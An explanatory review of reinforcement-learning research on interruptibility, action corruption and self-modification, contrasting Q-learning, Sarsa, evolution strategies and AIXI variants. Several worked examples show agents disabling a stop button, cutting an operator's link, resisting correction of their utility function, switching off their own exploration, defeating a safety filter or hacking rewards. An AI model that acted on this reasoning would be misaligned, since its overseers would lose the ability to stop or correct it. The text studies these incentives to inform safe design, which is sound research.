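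An off-policy learner can do this because most of these faults change what a command achieves. In a simulated arm with a slipping elbow, for example, each command moves the joint 0.05 radians too far. The learner still records the command it gave, and learns that it now has a different result. Old records can hinder learning because they describe a body the robot no longer has. After the two most disabling leg faults, SAC did best early on when the experimenters kept its networks but deleted its stored experiences.

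Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, automate the decision to start relearning. Their robot has a learned model that predicts the next 15 steps. If the prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average, the robot starts to retrain both the model and its policy. In one test, they cut three actuators in one hind leg of a simulated quadruped to a third of their speed. The quadruped's gait stabilised after about four minutes on average, although in one further run it never did. They also put socks on the rear wheels of a physical model car, which made it spin out in corners until it learned to drive a little more slowly.

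In all these experiments, the experimenters caused the damage. The robots had to find the best way to act with a damaged body, but they had no chance to learn which of their own actions would damage it. A robot could do the first task very well and still fail at the second. The crate robot, for example, correctly learns to keep carrying crates with a worn motor, but it still wears out every new motor it gets.

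Domberg and Schildbach's method would make the second task harder. It retrains only on data from after the detected change, because older data may no longer be accurate. If the robot had broken its own leg, the excluded data would include the action that broke it. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. That is possible in a simulator, but a robot with one body and no spare parts cannot learn to avoid permanent damage this way, whichever update rule it uses.

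Miles tries to solve this by having a copy of the agent take the damage. His algorithm, "just-copy-it", uses Q-learning until a sensor detects that a nearby square would modify the agent. It then creates a copy, sends it to that square, and waits for 1,000 steps while the copy collects reward. The original accepts the modification only if the copy earns more per step than the original did. This agent learned to avoid the soap, because only the copy lost its memory, and it usually avoided the whisky.

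The algorithm needs a sensor that detects modifications in advance and an environment where the agent can copy itself, and both would be hard to provide for a robot. Testing a modification on a copy can also mislead the agent. In one run it drank the whisky because its drunken copy had been lucky. It consistently refused a camera that would have let it see further, because the copy couldn't learn to use the extra information in time. Miles notes that the agent would also accept a bomb that takes a million steps to go off.

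## Are the useful and the harmful ignorance one property?

The maximum in Q-learning's update rule leads a Q-learner both to leave an off switch alone and to wear out its own motor. This could be specific to Q-learning, and another algorithm might have the useful ignorance without the harmful kind. Langlois and Everitt examine this by writing overrides, faults and added noise as one mathematical function and working out which policy each of several learning methods converges to.

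### One function for every cause

The standard model of a learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount γ. In this model, the agent always executes the action it chooses.

Langlois and Everitt add the function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. They call π, which gives the intended actions, the virtual policy, and P_A, which gives the executed actions, the empirical policy.

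The cause of a modification appears only in the numbers that the function returns:

| Cause | Probability of executing action a |
|---|---|
| No modification | π(a) |
| Operator's override | θI · π^INT(a) + (1 − θI) · π(a) |
| Motor that fails half the time | ½ · π(a), plus ½ if a is "halt" |
| Whisky, with m possible moves | 0.1 · π(a) + 0.9/m |
| Rule that forbids some moves | 0 if a is forbidden, otherwise π(a) divided by the total probability of the permitted moves |

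If θI is ½ and the interruption policy is to halt, the override has the same formula as the faulty motor. In this model, an operator who stops the robot on half of its steps is then equivalent to a motor that fails on half of them.

The function takes the whole policy as its input, not just the action the policy picked, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

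Researchers still use the model in this way. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* extends it to drones that see only part of their surroundings and lets the function depend on a flight's whole history. The simulated supervisor that overrides the drone can represent a remote pilot, an automatic collision-avoidance system or a malicious intruder.

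The model does not cover every kind of self-damage. For example, the "soap" square that clears an agent's Q-table changes the values that determine the policy, while P_A only changes what happens to the policy's choices.

### Four objectives and what each leaves out

Different learning methods aim for the final policy to satisfy different conditions, or objectives. The four objectives below lead to different policies when there are modifications. Otherwise, they all lead to a policy that collects the most reward possible, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

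Under **reward maximisation**, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, regardless of how that reward came about. Evolution strategies and other forms of policy search do this. Modifications affect the total, so the best policy under this objective is the one that does best with the modifications in place. Langlois and Everitt note that the objective is fairly rare in practice, because search is usually much harder for a learner that ignores states and transitions.

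**Bellman optimality.** This is the objective of Q-learning, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The Q-values have to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, b)],

where E is the average over possible next states, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. P_A appears nowhere in this. The equations are those of the unmodified problem, so their solution is the best policy for a world without modifications. The proof takes one line and holds for any function P_A, whatever the cause of the modification.

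**Virtual policy value.** The maximum gives way to an average over the agent's own policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π.

The policy must also pick the action with the highest value in its own table. P_A is again absent, so the solution is still the best policy for the unmodified world. This is the objective of Virtual (Safe) Sarsa.

The **empirical policy value** uses the same equation, except that a′ comes from P_A. This is the objective of ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa. For any fixed policy, the resulting Q-values correctly give what the agent will collect if it executes a now and then follows its policy, subject to all later modifications. The agent's mistake is to use these values to pick the action that would be best to execute, even though the action it picks may not be the one it executes.

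An experiment in the paper's appendix isolates this last mistake. The agent makes a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification makes the machine execute an action less often the more probability the policy gives it. Sarsa correctly learns that the first action is worth 1 and chooses it every time, but the machine executes it only about 2% of the time, and the average reward is −0.46. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do the same. Evolution strategies gives the worst action a probability of 0.65 and the best action 0.02, and gets an average reward of 0.55.

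| Objective | Learner | Modification of the current action | Modification of later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Counts | Counts |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Ignores | Ignores |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores | Ignores |
| Empirical policy value | Sarsa | Ignores | Counts |

This matters for oversight because an agent can escape a modification in two ways. It can change its situation beforehand, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling a switch. Or it can change its policy so that the modification doesn't apply, for instance by making a neural network look harmless to the person who inspects it. Reward maximisation favours both. Sarsa's objective favours only the first, because its values account only for later modifications. The other two objectives favour neither. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier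 experiment in which a learned filter blocked an agent's bad actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

Another oddity of Sarsa's objective is that sometimes no policy satisfies it. Suppose there is one state with three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9. The machine executes the action the agent chooses, unless the policy picks action 3 with certainty, in which case it executes action 2.

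For a policy that always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8, which is more than 2, so the agent should switch to action 3. Once it picks action 3 every time, that action is worth only 1 + 0.9 · (−2) = −0.8, so it should switch back. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because action 3 is still better whenever the probability of picking it is below 1.

This example depends on a sudden jump when the probability reaches 1. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a related problem in which the results of an action depend directly on the agent's policy, such as when other drivers cut off a self-driving car because they know it is timid. They prove that if small changes in policy have only small effects, at least one policy picks only actions that are best when the agent follows that policy. But they give cases in which a learner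 never settles on such a policy.

### Why "off-policy" is not quite the dividing line

Leike and colleagues attribute the difference between their agents to off-policy versus on-policy learning. That explanation fits Q-learning and Sarsa, but not Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy and still ends up with the same values as Q-learning. As exploration fades, the action Virtual Sarsa draws from its policy in s′ is almost always the highest-valued one, so the equation for virtual policy value becomes the Bellman optimality equation.

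Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for the whole family. Their general rule is Sarsa's update, except that a′ can come from any source. Suppose that the way of drawing a′ stabilizes over time, and that exploration and update sizes meet the conditions in the Q-learning proof. If a table is consistent with that way of drawing a′, it is the only such table, and the learner converges to it. Q-learning draws the highest-valued action, Virtual Sarsa draws from the policy, and Sarsa draws from P_A. Only the source of a′ determines whether modifications enter the values.

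"On-policy" therefore covers learners that behave quite differently. Virtual Sarsa ignores all modifications, Sarsa accounts for the later ones, and evolution strategies accounts for them all. REINFORCE, a classic on-policy method that makes an action more likely after it has led to high reward, behaves like none of these. In the game with inverted preferences, it divided its choices almost evenly between the best action and the middle one, averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behavior to later work.

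There are also exceptions among methods that can learn off-policy. The values learned by Shani and colleagues' method, for example, include a known amount of exploration noise.

The source of a′ also depends on what counts as part of "the policy". In Langlois and Everitt's whisky world, the drink mixes random moves into the agent's choice after the policy has made it. In Leike and colleagues' original, it raises the exploration rate inside the agent's program. Q-learning would drink the whisky in both versions. In the second, a Virtual Sarsa learner that drew its next action using the raised rate would include the random moves in its values, so it could learn to walk around the flask. The convergence theorem wouldn't apply to that learner, because the theorem requires exploration to fade.

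So in the original worlds, Virtual Sarsa could in principle leave the off switch alone and also avoid the whisky. This separates the useful ignorance from the harmful, but the separation depends on where the change happens, not on whether anyone wanted it. The same learner would still overlook a worn motor, because the wear takes effect after the policy has chosen an action. It would also learn to avoid an operator who deliberately raised its exploration rate.

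### One learner, two worlds

Langlois and Everitt trained the same four learners on the off-switch world and the whisky world. The main text reports 15 training runs and 10^8 steps. An appendix instead gives 10 runs of 10^7 steps and states that for each learner, all 10 runs ended with the same behaviour.

Both worlds needed changes. In the original off-switch world, the first interruption repeats until the end of the episode, so whether an action is interrupted depends on the past. P_A depends only on the current state and the policy, so the adapted world has an extra square. The first interruption moves the agent there, and every later action on that square also triggers an interruption.

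Their smaller whisky world is four squares by two instead of six by three. Biased random moves replace 90% of a drunk agent's choices, and 40% of these moves go left, 40% down, 10% right and 10% up. A drunk agent that keeps choosing to go right, towards the gold, therefore attempts to move right only 19% of the time and left 36% of the time.

In each world, the researchers took the first point where the agent could go either way and recorded whether its final policy was more likely to move towards the button or flask, or away from it.

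| Learner | Leaves the off switch alone? | Avoids the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

Every learner behaves correctly in only one of the two worlds. Results from two small grids would be weak evidence by themselves, but the theory predicts every entry in the table, so the experiment mainly confirms that the effect appears within a feasible amount of training.

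### A robot with three routes

In these experiments each agent met only one hazard. A robot at work may meet both on the same trip, and its owners then need it to ignore one and count the other. Suppose that a robot can reach a goal worth 50 by three routes:

- Route 1 costs 2 and crosses a zone where people stop the robot half the time.
- Route 2 costs 1 and crosses a patch of acid that stops its motor half the time.
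- Route 3 costs 4. It disables the stop button on the way and avoids the acid.

When something stops the robot, it gets no reward for the goal, but the penalty for the route still applies. There is no discounting, and the log records "halt" as the executed action in both zones.

Q-learning compares the two actions in its data from the supervised zone. Driving on is worth 50 and halting is worth 0, so it uses the higher value, and route 1 is worth 50 − 2 = 48. It also uses 50 for the acid, so route 2 is worth 50 − 1 = 49. Route 3 is worth 50 − 4 = 46. The robot drives through the acid because route 2 has the highest value.

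Sarsa averages over what the machine actually executed, so each zone is worth ½ · 50 + ½ · 0 = 25. Route 1 is then worth 23 and route 2 is worth 24, while route 3 is still worth 46, so the robot disables the button. Evolution strategies would do the same, because these values are also the average total rewards.

The owners want route 1. They stop the robot for reasons of their own and don't want it to plan around them, but they do want it to protect its motor. That means counting the acid and leaving out the people:

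| Hazards that the calculation includes | Route 1 (people) | Route 2 (acid) | Route 3 (disables button) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 | 49 | 46 | Route 2 |
| Both | 23 | 24 | 46 | Route 3 |
| Only the people | 23 | 49 | 46 | Route 2 |
| Only the acid | 48 | 24 | 46 | Route 1 |

A compromise between ignoring and counting doesn't work either. Suppose the robot counts a fraction w of every expected loss. The expected loss from each hazard is 25, so route 1 is worth 48 − 25w and route 2 is worth 49 − 25w. Route 2 stays ahead by 1 whatever w is, so the robot never takes route 1. It drives through the acid if w is below 0.12 and disables the button if w is above 0.12.

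Even occasional stops can make disabling the button the better choice for a robot that counts every modification. If people stop the robot on a fraction p of its trips, route 1 is worth 48 − 50p. This is less than 46, the value of disabling the button, when p is above 0.04, so stopping the robot on one trip in 20 is enough.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Perhaps a cleverer learner could work out from experience which hazard is which. If it sees only states, executed actions and rewards, it can't.

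To see why, imagine a second world with the hazards swapped, so that the acid is on route 1 and the people are on route 2. The costs are the same, and each zone still stops the robot half the time. The owners now want route 2, which is worth 49 when the robot leaves the people out of its calculation, while route 1 is worth 23 because of the acid.

A learner is a rule that turns the log so far into a policy for the next step. The log starts empty in both worlds, so the first policy is the same. P_A, the transitions and the rewards also have the same values in both worlds, so each possible first log entry has the same probability in both. Each possible policy for the next step therefore has the same probability in both worlds too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

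Therefore, if the robot ends up on route 1 with probability x in the original world, it also does so with probability x in the swapped world, where route 1 is a mistake. Its chance of choosing correctly is x in the original world and at most 1 − x in the swapped one, so its average chance over the two worlds is at most 1/2. This holds for Q-learning, Sarsa and any other rule that works from the same log.

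Real logs contain more than this, but the extra detail doesn't determine whether the learner should ignore the person or the puddle. A camera would show a person in one zone and a puddle in the other, so the learner could tell the two apart. But a learner that took the people into account and ignored the acid would fit the same images and rewards just as well, and it would take route 2. The learner can choose correctly if the designers build in the knowledge that people have authority and puddles don't, but that knowledge doesn't come from the log.

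How long a stop lasts also doesn't reliably show whether an operator or damage caused it. Operators usually release the robot after a while and damage usually lasts, but a shutdown can be permanent and an overheated motor may recover in a minute. A learner that used duration as its test would ignore the overheating and learn to avoid the shutdown.

Even knowing that a person caused a stop may not be enough to decide whether the agent should ignore it. In their example of two self-driving cars, El Mhamdi and colleagues consider a malicious driver in front who brakes to teach the car behind him something dangerous. They want the learner to ignore his interruptions too, so that nobody can use the brake to corrupt what it learns. But if a robot's route passes a saboteur, its owners may well prefer that it learn from the stops and go another way. The right treatment depends on what the owners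 want, which P_A does not represent.

### What has to be added

The missing information can be quite small. If the designers know about the acid, they can subtract a little more than 1 from the reward for driving into it. Q-learning then values route 2 at less than 48 and takes route 1. This works for every kind of damage that the designers think of in advance, and for none that they overlook. (Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can also get both cases right through their choice of which action the log records.)

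The log could instead carry a label, like the interruption signal that El Mhamdi and colleagues give their agents. They consider this realistic because the environment could deliver the signal the same way it already delivers the reward. Their signal doesn't include the cause of an interruption, since every interruption in their model comes from a person. For the robot with three routes, the signal would have to turn on when people stop the robot but stay off when the acid stops it.

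A label also needs a rule for using it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots whose true reward function is unknown and whose supervisor has only an emergency stop. Its program gives each step a reward of −1 if the supervisor pressed the stop and 0 otherwise, so the robot learns to avoid being stopped. This is the reverse of safe interruptibility, but it makes sense in this setting because the stops are the main evidence of what the supervisor wants.

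Training a learner to avoid stops can still go wrong. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground, and a learner trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues got the lander to land by also keeping it close to an earlier policy that was already somewhat competent at the task. If the robot with three routes received the same −1 for every human stop, it would have one more reason to avoid route 1.

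## Would an ideally rational agent avoid the dilemma?

Q-learning and Sarsa are simple learning rules. A more capable agent might work out that its motor can wear out and what a stop button is for. Theorists test such possibilities by asking how the best possible agent would behave with unlimited computing power. They usually choose AIXI, an idealized, uncomputable agent defined by Marcus Hutter.

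### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI plans over a list of every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts, which consist of an observation and a reward. An environment whose shortest program is k bits long starts with a weight of 2^−k, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. After every percept, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that predicted it well. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximises

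Σ w_ν · V^π_ν,

where w_ν is the current weight of environment ν and V^π_ν is the total reward that π would collect there.

None of these programs contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it plans as if its policy were fixed and nothing in the environment could overwrite it. A well-known objection is that such an agent, installed in a real robot, might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because in every world it considers, it can still choose actions after the anvil lands.

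AIXI can represent a world where all rewards stop once an anvil falls, but it may have little evidence for such a world. A person learns to protect their head partly from minor knocks that leave them dizzy and clumsy. A knock to AIXI's computer would mostly affect its actions, which AIXI doesn't try to explain. But people who believed in an immaterial soul still avoided falling objects, so dualism alone doesn't seem to prevent this caution. Whether AIXI could learn it depends on a detail that its usual definition leaves open.

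### Two ways to treat actions the agent did not choose

The usual definition specifies what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could have produced. If an electrode in its circuits forces some actions, the history contains actions that AIXI would never have chosen, so the definition has to be extended. Researchers who study AIXI call this kind of interference action corruption, which is the same thing as an action modification.

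One extension keeps the executed actions in the record and plans the best continuation from there. The agent is then like someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The friend's bad moves show what such moves lead to, but they aren't evidence that the controller is faulty or that the new player will make the same moves.

The other extension discards the executed actions. It uses the percepts so far to recompute what AIXI would have done at each step, then plans from that reconstructed history. If the robot's arm pressed the wrong button, the recomputed history contains the right button, followed by the percepts that the wrong one produced. AIXI can then learn the mismatch as part of how the world responds to its choices.

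A small example shows the difference. A robot gets a reward of 1 per step for pressing button A and 0 for pressing button B, and the discount factor is 0.9. Engineers can send a current through the robot's circuits that makes it press B whatever it chose. They test this several times, switching the current off after each test. Later, a lamp shows that the current will come on at the next step and stay on. The robot can press A once more or spend the step cutting the cable, which earns nothing.

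| Estimated value | Press A | Cut the cable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping version | 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | Press A |
| Recomputing version | 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | Cut the cable |

The record-keeping version has learned from the tests only that B gives nothing. It plans to go on pressing A, and the current prevents it from ever earning another reward. The recomputing version has learned that choosing A gives nothing while the current is on. (The table assumes that the tests gave it enough evidence to be nearly certain.)

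The crate robot's log posed the same choice between executed and intended actions, and unlimited intelligence hasn't removed it.

### What the theorem says about anvils

A short theorem describes how corruption affects the recomputing version. Let μ be the real environment, and let f(a′ | a) be the probability that the machine executes a′ when the agent chose a; f may also depend on everything that has happened so far. Define a second environment, μ_f, that replaces the agent's choice with an action drawn from f and then responds as μ would. By the theorem, a recomputing AIXI in μ, with its actions corrupted by f, receives any given series of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. Since rewards are part of the percepts, both have the same expected reward.

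The proof follows from the definitions. Given percepts e, the recomputing version always chooses a\*(e), the actions AIXI would have chosen after seeing those percepts, regardless of what the machine executed. The probability of e is therefore a sum over all the action sequences the machine might have executed. Each term is the probability that f turns a\*(e) into that sequence, multiplied by the probability that μ produces e in response to that sequence. By definition, this sum is the probability that μ_f produces e in response to a\*(e).

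If f is computable and μ is on AIXI's list, then μ_f is on it too. So the agent needs only a hypothesis about a world that sometimes changes its moves, not one about its own hardware. This suggests an answer to the anvil problem. Before giving the robot strong arms, its engineers would let it learn some physics, and they would tamper with its circuits in harmless, reversible ways while it can see its own movements, as if in a mirror. It would find that its arm doesn't move as it chose when something disturbs a certain box of electronics, and that the disturbance follows the ordinary laws of physics. In the simplest worlds that fit this evidence, crushing the box would also change the agent's moves for good, perhaps with no reward ever again. The agent would then keep anvils away from the box, without ever representing that its choices come from inside it.

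The theorem shows only that the corrupted agent does as well as AIXI would in μ_f, not that AIXI does well there. AIXI chooses the best actions given its starting weights, but if these are unfortunate, or the engineers skip the harmless tests, it may still try the anvil. A real machine could only approximate AIXI. If it later got more computing power and recomputed its past, its earlier mistakes would look like corrupted actions. It might conclude that more computing power prevents corruption and seek more, though nobody has proved that this would happen.

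### The same theorem with a person at the switch

The theorem applies regardless of where the corruption comes from. A human override is also a function that replaces the agent's chosen action with another in some situations. If f describes the operator, the recomputing version behaves as AIXI would in a world whose rules include the operator's interventions, so it will plan around them whenever they reduce its reward.

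This is an inference from the theorem, which does not cover operators, but it takes only one substitution. Suppose the current in the example is an operator's remote control and the lamp signals a long shutdown. The numbers stay the same, so the robot cuts the operator's link. In the choice between three routes, it would take the one that disables the stop button once it had learned about both hazards, as Sarsa does.

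If operators intervene only when the robot is about to lose reward, for example by falling off a cliff, the recomputing version would have an incentive to allow the override and might even rely on it. But corrections matter most when the operators want something different from what the reward function rewards, and in those cases the robot has an incentive to prevent the corrections.

The record-keeping version plans as though it will choose all its future actions itself, so it does not interfere with the operator's link, but it also does not solve the anvil problem. Greater intelligence can help an agent tell an operator from an anvil, because AIXI can make full use of a camera, but the agent still values both by their effect on reward.

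### A universal learner that people can interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong show that an agent can be a very capable learner and still be safely interruptible, meaning that it learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again. They don't use AIXI to show this because earlier work had found that, without extra exploration, AIXI can fail to approach the best policy, even on average over time and even with no interruptions.

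They use a different uncomputable agent, which Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011. It has a numbered list of all computable deterministic environments, in which the same actions always produce the same percepts. It follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that is consistent with everything it has seen. Now and then it switches to a burst of random actions. A burst at time t lasts about log t steps, so the bursts grow longer with time.

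Orseau and Armstrong make the bursts start more often. In the original design, a burst starts at time t with probability 1/t, which would force the button's failure rate to shrink as slowly as 1/log(log t), so the button would still fail 38% of the time after a million steps. They raise the probability to about 1/√t, which lets the failure rate shrink like 1/log t.

The first part of the proof is that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Only about √t bursts start in the first t steps, so the agent nearly always follows the best policy for its chosen environment. The second part is that this environment is good enough. The agent only ever moves down the list, and it never moves past the true environment, because no evidence can contradict that one, so it must eventually settle. If it settled on a wrong environment whose policy kept losing a noticeable amount of reward,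 the right actions would expose the error within some fixed number of steps, τ. Random bursts of that length keep occurring. The chance that no interruption disturbs τ steps in a row shrinks only like (1/log t)^τ, slowly enough that infinitely many bursts are undisturbed and contain the right actions. Such a burst would expose the error, so the agent can't have settled on that environment.

The interruptions don't mislead this agent because the program logs forced actions as the agent's own. An environment stays on the list if it correctly predicts what follows from the executed actions, whoever caused them. This is the same record-keeping treatment as before, and it should have the same drawback of giving the agent no reason to avoid something that will corrupt its later actions.

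The guarantee would also hold for an agent that drops an anvil on itself, because the agent only has to match the best policy from wherever it has ended up. If it has destroyed everything it could earn reward with, the best policy can't earn anything either, so the gap between the two is zero and the agent counts as safely interruptible.

### When the goal itself can change

An override leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The standard analysis of goal changes is *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In its model, every action has one part that acts on the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. A utility function scores histories between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up discounted scores. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which is a deliberate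 exaggeration.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions.
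- A **realistic** agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts later actions from the policy it will really have by then.

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing well. If it stopped caring about the game, it would earn 0.1 per step by its original standard. The discount is 0.9, and the agent can submit the command without missing a move.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the new goal | Result |
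|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. For the hedonistic agent, the constant function is always an optimal choice, since no other can score higher. For the ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in what they do to the agent have equal value, so it may damage itself by accident. For the realistic agent, they prove that every policy it adopts will choose actions as good, by its original utility function, as those of its initial policy. They prove this one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse after some percept that might come next, taking the same action in the world and keeping the old policy has a higher value, so an agent that has chosen well so far won't adopt the new one. The guarantee covers only the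 histories the agent reaches.

The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on following its present policy, much as a Q-learner, by using a maximum in its update, assumes that it will go on taking its best action. The likeness isn't exact, because ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A learner that updates its table is still following one fixed rule from histories to actions. An agent can also be ignorant in this sense without lacking knowledge. Everitt and colleagues point out that it could have a correct model of self-modification and still use the ignorant calculation.

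The paper lists the main risk for each agent. The hedonistic agent may end up caring only about its own survival, so that it can keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent may damage itself, and the realistic one may resist modification. If the designers gave the realistic agent the wrong utility function and want to replace it, the agent has a reason to stop them. In the chess example, suppose the corrected agent would earn 0.2 per step by the old standard. Accepting the correction is worth 0.6 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.4 to the realistic agent and avoiding it is worth 6, so the agent would give up as much as 3.6 to prevent the change. This goes a little beyond the theorem, which covers only changes the agent makes to itself, but the calculation is the same.

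A realistic agent can also lose its ability to learn. Exploration usually lowers expected reward in the short run, so the agent may switch off its own exploration. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning what they want.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, express the same contrast with two conditions. An agent that is aware of self-corruption predicts what will happen if its policy is π now, including any later changes to that policy. An unaware agent predicts what will happen if its policy is π now and forever. Everitt and Hutter note that the unaware agent can be described as either incompetent, because it fails to protect its goal, or indifferent, because it acts as though it doesn't mind a change. An engineer who wants an agent to accept correction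 will prefer to call it indifferent, but the agent is equally vulnerable to damage whichever description is used.

They also argue that losing a goal is usually worse than breaking a sensor. A broken agent mostly leaves the world as it would have been without it, while an agent with a corrupted goal keeps working, possibly against its intended purpose.

An agent that is aware of possible changes to itself will protect only what it is maximising. If it maximises the sum of its future reward signals, it has no reason to protect the reward function that produces them, since a corrupted function may produce higher ones. To give it a reason, the designers have to make it predict possible futures and score them with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this for Q-learning and other learners that have no explicit model of the world.

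All these results assume perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the realistic agent's protection doesn't extend to imperfectly rational agents, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially if they can modify themselves.

### A learner that checks what it is about to learn

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an attempt to build something like the realistic agent from ordinary learning algorithms. The method treats each new experience as a possible modification of the agent. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured reward while doing worse at the task its designers intended.

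The method wraps an off-policy learner, which trains on a store of past experiences. It also trains a reward model, which predicts the reward of each action. When a new experience arrives with a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the program runs a check:

1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience in its store and one without it.
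2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting points and scores them with the reward model and Q-values that the agent has now, which stay frozen during the check.
3. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as high, the experience goes into the store. Otherwise the program discards it and restarts the episode.

Suppose the frozen scores are always within ε of the true return, the total discounted reward under the intended goal. Opryshko and colleagues prove that the check then rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because each of the two scores may be wrong by ε in the unhelpful direction. But nothing guarantees that ε is small. The agent needs a starting set of experiences that contain no hacking, because otherwise it can't use its scores to distinguish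 progress at the task from a trick.

The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In one grid world, the agent pushes diamonds, worth 1 per step, and rocks, worth −1. A switch changes the measured reward for rocks to 10, though the designers still want diamonds. The ordinary learner exploited this and the other flaws in the measured reward, while the modified learner's final performance was close to that of a learner trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. On the robots, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

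Without initial training on clean data, the method was no better than the ordinary learner. It also didn't reliably prevent hacking when the researchers compared policies after a single training step instead of a longer forecast. A policy changes only once its Q-values favour the new behaviour, and by then the agent already scores it favourably. Much of the method's success came from the frozen reward model. Freezing it after the initial training, without any check, was enough in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the model contained errors.

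The method's rule fairly clearly implies that this agent would accept new goals from humans only if learning them didn't lower its score by the old ones, though Opryshko and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose the owners of the rock-and-diamond world decide they want rocks after all and raise the reward for rocks to 10. The agent's current reward model still gives rocks −1. A copy that learns from the new rewards will push rocks, so the frozen model will score it lower and the program will throw the experience away. The agent rejects this honest change of goal for the same reason that it rejects the switch. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences.

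The agent would not resist its owners, though. The check determines which experiences it learns from, while an ordinary off-policy learner chooses its actions. That learner doesn't plan to protect its reward model, so engineers could replace the model by hand. An override should also cause no trouble if the program logs the forced actions and their rewards are the usual ones. The rewards would then match the reward model's predictions, and the experiences would enter the store without a check.

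For the same reason, the method doesn't protect the agent from most self-damage. The agent can refuse to learn from a bad experience only after the experience has happened. It could still wear out its motor or walk onto the soap that clears its Q-table, because its Q-values leave out the same losses as before.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The recomputing version of AIXI learns about its own fragility indirectly. A more direct approach is to make the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study the simplest version, joint AIXI, which treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence that an unknown program produces.

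Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment, such as one where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 at each step and receives the same digit back as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability the agent gives to the rewards it has actually seen falls towards zero. These sequences have to be uncomputable, and the agent might never produce one, but its own choices are uncomputable too, so nothing rules it out. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

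A more thorough solution lets the agent be one of its own hypotheses. Reflective AIXI does this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, but a seriously limited one because it still assumes unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build agents that form beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent, the way it learns, and any other agents. If the true universe is among those the agent considers, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even about itself. The theory is mainly about games between similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays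 than if both do. Two identical copies of an agent can cooperate in this game because each takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose.

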